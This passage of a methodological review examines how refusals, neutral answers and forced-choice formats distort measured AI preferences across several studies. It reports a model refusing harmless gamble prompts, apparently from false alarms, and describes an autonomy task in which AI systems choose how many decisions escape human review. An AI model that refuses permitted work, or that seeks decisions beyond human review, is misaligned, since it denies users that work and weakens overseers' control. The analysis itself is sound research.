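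Mazeika and colleagues score a pair as 50–50 when a model picks the same letter in both orders. For a single pair of goods, this leaves the crossing in the same place as dropping the non-answers would. But an exchange rate also depends on comparisons within each country, such as 10 American lives against 100. If those stay clear while half of the comparisons between countries come out as 50–50, regardless of the numbers of lives, the slope a stays about the same. If the researchers also test the same numbers for both countries, the gap between the curves shrinks by about half, and a true rate of 10 appears as roughly 3.

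This error is probably smaller in practice, because the sampling procedure favours pairs with similar fitted utilities, which tend to lie on both sides of the crossing. But the error pushes the rate toward 1, so constant letters are more likely to have hidden a preference between countries than to have created one.

The same paper estimates a threshold more directly in an experiment on money and time. The model chooses between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of up to 60 months, and a logistic curve gives the later sum that it values as much as $1,000 now. Mazeika and colleagues exclude any model whose replies don't produce a consistent curve from the main analysis. Their finding that larger models discount the future hyperbolically, with value falling quickly at first and more slowly later, therefore applies only to models with consistent curves.

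*Utility Engineering* also tested whether the utilities fitted to forced choices predict what models say when they can answer freely. One question was which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility on more than 60% of such questions. This measure counts declining to name a painting the same as naming a less valued one, so the remaining answers could include refusals. The result is decent evidence that forced choices reflect something that also guides free answers, but a question about which painting to save is much less likely to prompt a refusal than one about letting someone die.

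### What a constant "A" means

When a model picks the same letter in both orders of the options, Mazeika and colleagues call this a learned strategy for expressing indifference. In Appendix G they show that GPT-4o tends to default to "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "B". Their main evidence for indifference is that averaging over the two orders improves predictions.

A simple bias toward a letter would produce the same results. Let u be GPT-4o's preference for a sum of money over the car, and d a fixed bias toward "A". The model answers "A" when u + d is above zero if the money is option A, and when d − u is above zero if the car is. It answers "A" in both orders whenever u lies between −d and d, even if it prefers one of the options. For example, the true threshold might be $2,000, with the bias outweighing the preference at any sum from $1,200 to about $3,300. GPT-4o would then answer "A" both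 times at $3,000 despite preferring the money. It would also choose consistently at $1,000 and $10,000, as it did.

Averaging over both orders cancels d, so it improves the predictions whether the constant letter reflects indifference or only a bias. We therefore can't tell from the improvement which explanation is right. The threshold stays at $2,000 under either explanation, as long as the bias is equally strong in both orders.

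Language models also favour certain letters on questions that have a correct answer. In a review of earlier work, Didenko and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-30B on a balanced sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" only 15.8%. A model answering a factual question isn't indifferent between the right answer and a wrong one, though it may not know which is which. Constantly choosing one letter therefore looks more like a general fallback for when the model has no strong reason to choose either option. True indifference is only one of several possible reasons for that.

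The order of the options can also have a large effect when their consequences are clearly stated. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In one model, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points. An average over both orders would be far from the rate under either one, so an average near 50% would be weak evidence that the model was indifferent about cooperating.

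One way to test the indifference explanation would be to leave out every pair with a constant letter, fit the utilities to the remaining choices, and then compare the utilities of the two options in each omitted pair. If the constant letter reflects indifference, the two utilities should be nearly equal. If it comes from a bias, they should differ by up to some fixed amount. If the model gives a constant letter because it avoids choosing between people, the differences could be any size, and constant letters should be more common in questions about deaths than in questions about cars.

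That last possibility matters most for exchange rates between lives. If a model would have refused but may only write "A" or "B", it might always write the same letter, and the 50–50 score would make its unwillingness to choose look like a judgement that the lives have equal value. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have "preferential gaps", or pairs of options that it doesn't rank. However, they measure completeness by how confidently a model chooses, and a forced choice gives the model no direct way to report a gap. Their finding that larger models are more decisive doesn't show that those models would rank more pairs if they could decline.

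They also tested whether wording affected the results by changing the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels (for example, "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2"). GPT-4o's fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these versions, which makes it less likely that they depend on trivial details of the prompt. But every version still required a choice between two options, so these checks don't rule out a distortion caused by the forced choice, which could have affected them all in the same way.

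### One person against 100 animals

Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven language models a set of dilemmas that psychologists had already used with adults and children. In each, two boats are sinking and the respondent can save only one. In the informative cases, one boat holds one person and the other holds 1, 2, 10 or 100 animals, either all dogs or all pigs. The mirror cases put several people against one animal. The researchers asked each question 50 times.

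They turn the answers into a score with the formula log2(2x), where x is the larger number of passengers. Four models scored exactly 14.966 on the dog questions, with a standard deviation of zero: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Six of the seven had the same score on the pig questions. The number is the maximum of the scale, because the four informative cases are worth

log2(2) + log2(4) + log2(20) + log2(200) = 1 + 2 + 4.322 + 7.644 = 14.966

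Jotautaitė and colleagues explain that a score of 14.96 means always choosing humans. A model gets this score if it saves the person in all four cases, whether it would switch at 101 dogs, at a million, or never. The score is therefore best treated as a censored observation that puts the threshold above 100 animals and sets no upper limit.

The 50 repetitions give a little more information, but only if one assumes a slope. If none of the 50 replies favours the 100 dogs, the probability of such a reply is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. The threshold must then be at least 190 dogs with a slope of 10 per tenfold increase, and at least 2,500 with a slope of 2. The slope cannot be estimated for a model that never switches, so the safe statement is still "more than 100".

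The ceiling also limits the comparison with people. Adults averaged 9.89 on the dog questions and 12.30 on the pig questions, and children averaged 0.24 and 4.58. Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that language models favour humans more strongly than people do. The direction of that result holds, because the ceiling can only make the models' scores too low. But the size of the difference is uncertain, since many adults probably reached the ceiling too. If 82% of adults had the maximum score on the pig questions and the rest scored zero, the mean would be 12.3 and the standard deviation 5.7, close to the 12.30 and 5.43 in the data. The difference between the averages could then come entirely from the share of respondents who always saved the person, and wouldn't show that the models' thresholds are higher than those of the adults who did the same.

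The paper takes its scoring from an earlier study by Wilks and colleagues and doesn't explain how "can't decide" is scored. This hardly matters for the models at the ceiling, because a single "can't decide" in the four informative cases would have lowered their score unless it counted as saving the person. It matters more for Qwen3, which scored 13.407 on the dog questions, and for the human averages, because an average score doesn't show whether respondents couldn't decide between a person and 100 dogs or would save the dogs.

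The models did use the neutral answer elsewhere. When the choice was between one dog and one pig, their average answers ranged from 1.84 to 2.00, which the researchers describe as neutrality. If 2 stands for "can't decide", this description makes sense, and several models gave that answer every time. The models therefore seem to have chosen to save the person rather than 100 dogs even though they could have declined. The dog and pig results also make it unlikely that the maximum scores came from a habit of picking whichever boat comes first.

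Asking again after an invalid reply could still have removed some evidence, because it has the same effect as dropping refusals if each attempt is independent. Suppose a model would choose the 100 dogs 20% of the time, but refuses in nine out of ten of those cases. After repeated asking, only 2.4% of its valid answers would favour the dogs, and there would be a 29% chance that none of 50 valid answers did. If that happened, the model would get the maximum score on that question even though 18% of its first replies were refusals. The paper doesn't report how often the researchers had to ask again, which would show whether such a case is realistic.

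The study treats non-answers differently in its other tasks. When models judged whether statements about using animals were morally acceptable, it counted replies outside the two permitted labels as refusals. These were about 1.8% of GPT-3.5's moral judgements. When models were asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals, the study reported refusals as a result. On average, models objected to or refused 95% of the prompts about cats, dogs and dolphins, but they usually continued those about pigs, cows and chickens. Refusals can therefore depend heavily on the animal. If they were that uneven in the boat dilemmas, asking again might affect the thresholds for dogs and pigs differently.

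A third set of questions makes the high scores harder to interpret. In these, a person and a chimpanzee are dying and there is medicine for only one. The model answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that it is equally right to save either. When the prompt gave the two the same cognitive capacity, all seven models answered 4 every time. People favoured the human, averaging 1.72 when both had high capacity and 2.08 when both had low capacity.

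Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that language models base their choices on cognitive capacity and not on species, and that they save a person over 100 dogs because they treat the person as having greater capacity. This fits most of the models but not Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 4 on all six questions, including one where the human had high capacity and the chimpanzee low. Maverick also saved the person in every informative boat case. Its 4s look more like a reluctance to rank individuals than exact ties. An analyst who treated every 4 as indifference would conclude that the model values one person as much as one chimpanzee but more than 100 dogs, though much of that difference may come from the change in the answer scale.

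### Prices outside the range, and models without a threshold

Cedro and colleagues calculate averages as if their limits of €0.10 and €1,000 were exact prices. This distorts Mixtral's average price, as noted earlier, but it has the largest effect when they translate the question about waiting for an hour into other languages. Mixtral 8x22B accepted no sum up to €1,000 in Dutch or Chinese, and neither did Llama 3.3 in Chinese. The next table gives the average price across the paper's six models and the median calculated from the same prices.

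| Language of the prompt | Average price | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| English | €4.56 | €3.57 |
| French | €20.75 | €6.77 |
| Dutch | €174.28 | €6.74 |
| Chinese | €335.94 | €5.35 |

Language affects the price the models put on waiting, and for two models asked in Chinese the effect is very large. The median price is only half again as high in Chinese, and it doesn't depend on how far above €1,000 the missing prices are. The average is about 74 times as high, at €335.94, which isn't representative of any of the six models. It also depends on the highest sum tested. If the researchers had tested sums up to €10,000 and the same two models had still declined, the average would have been €3,335.94.

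Their average ranks don't have this problem, because a price above €1,000 ranks highest whatever its exact value. Mixtral is by far the most expensive of the six models by average price, but by average rank it is third and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most expensive.

A "No" in this study may also be something like a protest. In at least one scenario, each of the six models turned down or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience, such as a refund for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. Survey respondents who vote against a plan because they distrust it are reacting in a similar way. If distrust also leads a model to decline some offers that involve a wait, treating those answers as judgments that the payment is too small makes the estimated threshold too high.

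Asking the models to reason before answering changed both results. In the waiting scenario, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o stopped rejecting free money, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude rejected it less often. The price of an hour's wait fell for all six models. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €3.23, and Mixtral's from €7.95 to €0.55. Less distrust could explain the lower prices, but reasoning may also have changed how the models weighed time against money.

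Some models have no threshold, even within the tested range. Bin Tareaf studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing if the offer is rejected, but in an altered version the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. A responder who wants points should therefore reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40.

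At first, the same language model played both roles, so a model that always proposed generous splits never had to respond to a low offer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. Of the twelve open-weight models, only the one trained for reasoning set its threshold where the payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way there, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed one.

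An overall rejection rate can't identify these cases. A model that rejects the five lowest offers and accepts the other four rejects 56% of the time, but so does a model that rejects 56% of offers at every level. The second model has no threshold, yet a logistic curve fitted to its answers would still produce one. With 180 answers, chance could easily produce a slope of 0.01 per point in either direction, which would give a meaningless threshold of about 55 points or about 10. A plot of the acceptance rate at each offer would show the problem.

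The same study shows how a default for unreadable replies can influence a result. In another of its games, agents try to agree on one name from a list of ten. Originally, all agents saw the names in the same order, and the program replaced each unreadable reply with the first name on the list. In a later version, each agent saw the names in its own random order, and the program replaced unreadable replies with random names. Agreement then took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long for seven of eight models. Bin Tareaf attributes the earlier speed to the models' shared preferences among the names. Because the order and the default changed together, some of the difference could also come from the original default, which turned every unreadable reply into a vote for the same name.

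### Rankings that barely move

Didenko and colleagues tested their handling of refusals more thoroughly than the other studies did. They ranked twenty language models separately in four roles, such as adviser and agent. Their main result is Kendall's W, which measures how well these rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran 48 versions of this analysis, varying the averaging method and how they treated refusals, a duplicated question and questions with few valid answers.

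W ranged from 0.716 to 0.741 on the axis from obedience to emancipation, compared with an expected average of 0.25 for unrelated rankings. Replacing unusable replies with the most common answer to the same question changed W by at most 0.0051. Of the 2,658 unusable English replies, 51 were explicit refusals, and most of the others were blank or unreadable.

The replacement covered only 1,518 replies because 38 combinations of a model and a question had no usable answers, and so no most common answer to fill in. Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite each had 11 such questions out of 225, so their overall scores could differ by up to 4.9 percentage points depending on what they would have answered. The twenty models' scores range from 55.1% to 83.9%, with neighbouring scores about 1.5 points apart on average, so a 4.9-point change could move a model past about three others.

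Stable rankings are also little evidence of whether a model's score is above or below a given threshold. Suppose every model refused 60% of the time when it would otherwise have chosen the emancipative option. After dropping the refusals, a true share of 84% would appear as 68%, and a true share of 55% as 33%. Every score would be too low, but the order of the models and W would stay the same.

The fixed order of the options is another possible source of error. The emancipative or secular action came second in 129 of the 141 questions where the researchers could identify the direction automatically. If a model picks the same letter whenever it has no preference, the benchmark therefore counts that habit as a cultural value, usually traditional for the first option and emancipative for the second. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but the original records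 do not include the number of questions, the models tested or the size of the effects. The researchers plan to retest some of the models with the options in both orders.

They also warn against treating refusals as a sign of a model's values, because refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policies that differ between countries. The same caution applies to exchange rates between lives. If two companies train their models to avoid different subjects, an analyst who drops or recodes the refusals could get different estimates for the two models, even if both would make the same choices when forced to answer.

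## Experiments that add or remove a neutral answer

Most of the estimates above come from a single answer format, so they can't show how much the format affected them. Researchers can measure this effect by asking the same question with and without a neutral answer and comparing the replies.

### GPT-4o with and without "No preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, revisited the exchange rates between countries from Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*, with and without a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving one person from country A and one person from country B. One scale had four points, from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", and the other added "No preference" in the middle. They used the same 11 countries as *Utility Engineering*, put every pair in both orders and asked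 each question three times, for a total of 330 ratings per scale.

On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A fixed preference for one position can't explain the four-point ranking. A model that always answered "Somewhat prefer Option A" would also give every country a score of 0.50, because each country appears equally often as A and as B. Chance could explain only small differences, because each country's score averages 60 ratings. A model that chose randomly between the two "somewhat" answers would usually score each country within about 0.04 of 0.50.

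Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o values lives equally when a neutral answer is allowed, and that the ranking results largely from forcing a choice. They note that they averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility curves. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking depends on the answers allowed, but it doesn't show which format reveals GPT-4o's preference. "No preference" could mean that the two lives have equal value, that the difference is too small to report, or that the model avoids ranking people by nationality, regardless of what it would choose if forced.

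The second explanation doesn't fit well with a large exchange rate. Suppose GPT-4o treats ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, with a slope of 2. Forced to choose between one American life and one Japanese life, it would pick the Japanese life 88% of the time. If it answered "No preference" only on close calls, with the band from case B, it would give that answer in about 22% of these comparisons. For that figure to reach 99%, the band would have to be so wide that GPT-4o would still say "No preference" half the time between one Japanese life and about 20,000 American ones. Either the true exchange rate is much closer to one, or GPT-4o gives the neutral answer for some reason other than the choice being close.

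Varying the number of lives would help separate these explanations. Khan and colleagues always put one life on each side, so their data can't show a threshold. If "No preference" is still an option, a model that values lives equally should save two people over one, whichever country the two come from. A model that avoids comparing nationalities might stay neutral at two to one, or even at a hundred to one.

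If GPT-4o were used in a system that had to select somebody, its forced ranking on the four-point scale might predict the outcome better than its answers on the five-point scale.

A middle option doesn't always have such a large effect. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked models to rate job applicants' cover letters on scales with four, five or six points. The standard deviation of the average ratings across the three scales was at most 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. A midpoint probably matters less when there are reasons to rate one letter above another.

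The country experiment covers only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and would be inexpensive to repeat on current models. At least one later study of preferences, *Incoherent Values?* (2026), kept the forced choice. It lets some models reason before they answer, but their final answer must be "A" or "B".

### Neutral answers that models avoid, or always choose

Models don't always choose a neutral answer when a question about lives offers one. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When the researchers added a coin flip as a third answer, the models rarely chose it and were much less indecisive than people who had faced the same kind of dilemma.

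The models' choices also varied little in the version without a coin flip. Across 14 pairs of patients, people picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The eight models with published figures, including GPT-4o, did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time.

Several differences could explain why GPT-4o always answered "No preference" about nationalities while models seldom chose a coin flip when allocating kidneys. Giving a kidney to the younger patient is defensible, but there is no comparable reason to prefer a Japanese life to an American one. A coin flip also allocates the kidney, so it is a decision and not only a sign of indifference. And Dickerson and colleagues kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, which may have encouraged models that started by choosing a patient to keep doing so.

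They also fine-tuned models on a small set of human decisions, which made the models express indecision more often. The rate of neutral answers therefore depends partly on training, and two models could have different rates even if they would make largely similar choices when forced to choose.

Researchers may remove a neutral answer when models choose it too often. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a pilot in which models could favour themselves, favour others or choose a balanced option, and every model chose "Balanced" every time. The researchers then switched to two options, such as keeping all of $100 or donating all of it. They also added a role-play framing and required a single-letter answer, partly to reduce hedging, so the two versions differ in more than the missing option. The second version can still show which extreme a model prefers, but its altruism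 score is based only on choices between extremes, which the models in the pilot never chose when a balanced option was available.

### Leaving neutral answers out of a ranking

Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values in two ways for each of their 24 models. The "stated" ranking came from asking the model which of two values should take priority, and the "revealed" ranking came from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where each action served some of the values. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

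When models could answer "equal" or "depends", 48.2–100% of the stated answers were neutral. The next table shows how the correlation changed depending on which answers were allowed. Its last column shows whether more capable models had higher correlations, based on the 16 models with a score on a general capability index.

| Where neutral answers were allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Relation to capability |
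|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Stated preferences only | about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Stated and revealed preferences | near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

A researcher who used only the second format might report that capable models act more consistently on their values, but one who used only one of the other two formats would not. The p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the lowest of the three p-values.

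Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers from both rankings. They say this explains the rise to 0.7, because it removes weak or indeterminate comparisons. If a model forced to choose settles such comparisons more or less arbitrarily, removing them should make the stated ranking more reliable.

Dropping non-answers can also distort a ranking, because it leaves each value with different opponents. Suppose a model gives only two definite answers about creativity, both times choosing it over the value it ranks lowest. Creativity then wins 100% of its comparisons and ranks above privacy, which wins 80 of 100 against a mixture of values, even though the evidence for privacy is much stronger.

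The correlation's fall to near zero may come mainly from a lack of data. If a model is neutral in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices are left to rank 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral in more than 99% of dilemmas, and they call the correlation unreliable when so few choices remain. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that these models act against their stated values.

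Where Llama volunteered an order between two values, its forced choices in the dilemmas matched that order fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7. This is encouraging, but the stated ranking excludes the comparisons Llama declined, so the correlation provides little evidence about whether forced answers to those comparisons are meaningful.

The models also differed in which neutral answer they chose. Gemma-3-4B chose "equal" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends". Counting both answers as ties might be accurate for Gemma but would misrepresent Qwen. In the dilemmas, the "equal" option read "Equal (Both actions are equally valid/invalid)", so a model that found both actions acceptable had to give the same answer as one that found both wrong.

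### Offering a way out of the dilemma

A model may answer "neither" because it rejects the trade or because it would choose an action that wasn't offered. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, using 307 dilemmas. About half were human conflicts based on film plots, and the rest were situations an AI system might face. They asked people and 15 language models to choose between two actions, and then added two more. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options left out.

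| Who wrote the two added options | People choosing either one | Models choosing either one |
|---|---|---|
| People (164 dilemmas) | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 62.2% | 82.0% |

Across all the dilemmas, both people and models chose an added option about 60% of the time. So in most cases, the two-option format recorded an action that the respondent would not have picked from the longer list. This suggests that some both-wrong answers reflect a search for a better action rather than a judgment that the two original actions are equally good.

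Although the totals were similar, the models chose the added options twice as often when GPT-5 had written them, while people chose options from the two sources at about the same rate. The gap appeared in other companies' models as well as in GPT-5. Choi and colleagues point out that the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the subject matter may explain some of the gap. But the wording of a third option could plausibly affect how often models choose it, so researchers who add one should test more than one wording.

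The instructions may also have favoured the added options by emphasizing ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict, and the rates changed when Choi and colleagues varied the prompt. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose either added option. Questions about saving lives may therefore draw compromises less often than the overall rate of 60%.

A compromise also differs from "No preference" because it adds an outcome that the original choice didn't offer. In the paintings experiment, a compromise might be to carry the person out first and then save whatever paintings time allows. Choosing this does not show that a model values a life and 1,000 paintings equally, and the model might still show a clear preference if it could save only one or the other. Analysts should therefore not count compromises as ties.

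Choi and colleagues asked about the same dilemmas in both formats, so their design could show which original action each compromise replaced. Their published comparison, however, is of the values that the chosen actions served. For GPT-5 in the film-based dilemmas, the share for wisdom rose by 8.4 percentage points and the share for freedom fell by 7.1. These changes don't show whether the compromises replaced the two original actions equally often, because the compromises served values of their own.

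### Options that attract answers on their own

A model may also choose a neutral option because it has learned to take such options whenever they appear. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found this behavior in small models trained on the outputs of larger ones or on human-written answers. He added multiple-choice refusals to the training data of some models, then tested them on school science questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", which was never correct.

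| Version of SmolLM2-1.7B | Correct without the fifth option | Chose the fifth option when offered | Correct with the fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 14% | 73% |
| Trained with 1% refusals | 77% | 63% | 34% |
| Trained with 7% refusals | 75% | 95% | 4% |

The models trained with refusals could still answer the questions, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they chose the fifth option. An analyst who saw only the replies given when that option was available would greatly overestimate how many questions the models couldn't answer. This habit can also occur without refusal training, since an unmodified model with 360 million parameters chose the extra option on 93% of a harder set of science questions.

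These models are far smaller than GPT-4o, and there is some evidence that GPT-4o doesn't always take a neutral option when offered one. In the boat dilemmas of Jotautaitė and colleagues, it always saved the person over the dogs, although it could have answered "can't decide". It could still default to the neutral option when comparing nationalities. A simple control would be to offer "No preference" as an answer when the choice is between one life and a hundred lives from the same country.

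Models may also behave differently when a neutral option is listed than when they answer in free text. Rath compared questions about social stereotypes in both formats. The questions on which training had removed a multiple-choice refusal were about as likely as the others to produce a stereotype in free text, and they accounted for only 2–3% of all free-text stereotypes. How often a model chooses "I cannot decide" from a list is therefore a poor substitute for how often it refuses unprompted.

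### Using forced answers to fill the gaps

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues found in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) that requiring a model to pick one of the listed answers generally lowers its refusal rate. This suggests a paired design for recovering the missing choices, in which the researcher asks each question many times with a forced choice and many times with non-answers allowed, starting a new conversation each time.

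Let p be the paintings' share of the forced answers at some N. When the model is free to decline, let g be the paintings' share of all replies and r the share of non-answers. If the model's hidden choice is always the one it makes when forced, then

p = g + hr

where h is the share of non-answers that hide a choice of the paintings. Rearranging gives

h = (p − g) / r

The design can distinguish the two models that gave identical counts earlier. The first, from case A, has a threshold of 1,000. The second, whose refusals depend only on N, has a threshold of 2,870. At N = 1,000, both choose the paintings 20% of the time and refuse 30% of the time. When forced to choose, the first picks the paintings 50% of the time, so h = 1, and the second picks them 29% of the time, so h = 0.29.

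If the question is asked 100 times in each format, the standard error of h in this example is about 0.2, so the estimate is rough. Asking it 10,000 times in each format reduces the standard error to about 0.02.

The assumption behind the formula is partly testable. If it holds, p must lie between g and g + r. In the earlier example, with 30 choices of the life, 30 of the paintings and 40 refusals, the upper bound is 70%. If that model chose the paintings 80 times out of 100 when forced to choose, either the excess is due to chance or forcing changed some answers in cases where the model would not have refused.

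Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption. Suppose that requiring a single-letter answer multiplies the second model's odds of choosing the paintings by 2.5. Its forced answers would then match the first model's at every N. The analyst would calculate h = 1 and a threshold of 1,000, and p would pass the test at every N. Dropping the refusals would have given 2,870, the correct threshold for the model's choices without that distortion, so adding the forced data would have made the estimate less accurate.

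In their review of earlier work, Didenko and colleagues report that forced formats change models' answers but that researchers disagree about the direction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers were close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects when models didn't have to pick from a closed list. These results don't concern lives, but an analyst can't assume that any distortion from the answer format will be small or will always favour the same option.

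As a partial safeguard, the researcher could force an answer in several ways, such as asking for a letter, the name of the chosen option, a rating on a four-point scale, or some reasoning followed by a choice. If h stays about the same across these formats, the hidden-choice interpretation becomes more plausible, although all the formats could share a bias. If h changes a lot, the model has no single forced answer to substitute for a refusal.

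Experimenters can also follow each refusal with "Which would you pick if you had to?" This links every refusal to a particular choice, which separate conversations can't do. But the model's refusal is still in the conversation when it answers, and may influence the choice.

Comparing separate conversations also requires a baseline for random variation. Rath ran the same models twice with different random seeds and found that, depending on the model, from less than 1% to 27% of refusals turned into stereotyped answers. So a refusal that becomes an answer in a forced run might also have become one in a second free run. Comparing shares over many runs avoids mistaking this variation for an effect of forcing.

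*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) comes close to a paired design. It gives models the same everyday dilemmas twice, once as a forced choice between two actions and once with a long free response. The researchers extracted the arguments from each long response and assumed that the response took a main position. That assumption is reasonable for comparing the values in short and long answers, but the analysis doesn't show what a model would choose when its long response takes no position.

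An analyst needs the hidden-choice assumption to treat forced answers as preferences that the model had but withheld. Estimating the forced-choice threshold doesn't require the assumption, because the forced answers measure that threshold directly, at least for the wording used.

Whether forced answers reveal a hidden preference is hardest to check in cases like GPT-4o's comparison of nationalities. GPT-4o gave a neutral answer every time, so g = 0, r = 1 and h = p. Any forced result from 0% to 100% therefore passes the test, and there are no free choices to compare it with. A paired experiment would have to include unequal numbers of lives, in the hope that GPT-4o chooses freely at some ratio. If it never does, the forced answers still show what it picks when it must choose, but the free replies cannot confirm that those picks reveal a hidden preference.

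## What triggers refusals and how they are recognised

Each way of handling refusals assumes a different reason for them, and most published studies report too little about their refusals for readers to check that assumption. A study of gambles gives more detail because one of its models refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

### A model that would not choose between gambles

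In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at the think tank Rethink Priorities offered language models a choice between a sure amount of some good and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. They varied the sure amount and fitted a logistic curve to find the indifference point, as one would to find a threshold. None of the questions sets a life against another good. A model that maximises expected value is indifferent between a sure 10 tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, while a risk-averse model would accept a sure amount below 10 instead of the gamble.

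The study used 21 tasks. Eight involved abstract tokens, seven concerned an AI system's own affairs, and six concerned human decisions such as investing a pension fund. In the autonomy task, for example, an AI system chooses between a framework that lets it make 45 of every 100 decisions without human review and one that will allow either 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5.5 refused at these rates:

| Question | Refused |
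|---|---|
| Tokens for the model itself, with no further consequence | 100% |
| Tokens for a person, with no further consequence | 69% |
| Scenarios about AI systems | 70% |
| Scenarios about human decisions | 33% |
| Autonomy task, gamble described first | 89% |
| Autonomy task, sure option described first | 1% |
| Bare gambles with no scenario | up to 33% |

On the same prompts, its predecessor Claude Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of 18,150.

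Mikaelson and colleagues think Opus 5.5 was reacting to the wording of the prompts, not the decision, when it refused. Their best evidence is the order effect, because the autonomy task offers the same two frameworks in either order. The refusals of bare gambles also suggest false alarms, since those prompts contain only numbers. The record of the two earlier models is weaker evidence, because it shows that something changed with Opus 5.5 or the filter in front of it, but doesn't show what changed.

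The order effect could also have arisen if Opus 5.5 almost always picked the option described first and the filter blocked replies that favoured the gamble. Refusals would then be common with the gamble first and rare with the sure option first, but they would depend entirely on which option Opus 5.5 chose. This would require a far stronger order bias than Opus 5 had. Swapping the options moved Opus 5's indifference point by only about one token, in a gamble on 20 tokens. Wording therefore seems the more likely cause, though the refusal rates alone aren't enough to settle the question.

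### Reading refusal as extreme caution

Elsewhere in the paper, Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5.5 "shows more extreme risk aversion", and they cite its high refusal rates in the same sentence. But a risk-averse model takes the sure option, so calling a model risk-averse because it refuses counts each refusal as a choice of the sure option, much as an analyst might count refusals as choices to save the life. They never use this coding in a calculation, since they exclude Opus 5.5, but their suggestion that leading models are moving toward extremes relies on it.

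A hypothetical model illustrates the effect of counting refusals as choices of the sure option. Suppose that a model is exactly risk-neutral in the autonomy task, with an indifference point of 45 decisions, and that each 7 additional sure decisions multiply the odds of it choosing the sure option by about 2.7. Suppose also that it refuses at Opus 5.5's rates, for reasons unrelated to its choice. When the gamble comes first, the sure option gets at least 89% of replies at every amount, so the model appears to avoid the gamble however small the sure amount is. When the sure option comes first, the estimated indifference point stays at about 45. Combining the two orders gives an estimate of about 29. An analyst could describe the same model as risk-neutral, clearly risk-averse or infinitely risk-averse, depending on which prompts the fit included.

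Opus 5's results are another reason to treat refusal and risk aversion separately. It was strongly risk-averse about autonomy and still answered every time. It was also most cautious with tokens meant for a person, whereas Opus 5.5 refused most often when the tokens were for itself. The two patterns partly overlap, since Opus 5 was unusually cautious on tasks about computing power and energy, which were also among the tasks Opus 5.5 refused most. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

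The prompts also don't specify what happens after a refusal. In the computing task, the AI system must run one of two routines, and if it refuses, it runs neither. If a refusal in actual use left the current arrangement in place, the outcome could fairly be called cautious, but the experiment has no such arrangement.

Dropping the refusals also leaves the two option orders unequally represented. Mikaelson and colleagues present both orders equally often so that any preference for the first or second option cancels out. At the refusal rates in the autonomy task, 99 of every 110 remaining answers would come from prompts with the sure option first, so such a preference would no longer cancel. Fitting each order separately and averaging the two indifference points would restore the balance, but the researchers would need about nine times as many calls with the gamble first to get the same number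 of answers from each order.

### Filter blocks and the model's own refusals

When a model writes its own refusal, the analyst can read whether the reason given is an objection to the trade or an inability to compare the options. But the filter that blocked Opus 5.5 returned only a refusal code, which Mikaelson and colleagues say kept them from investigating further.

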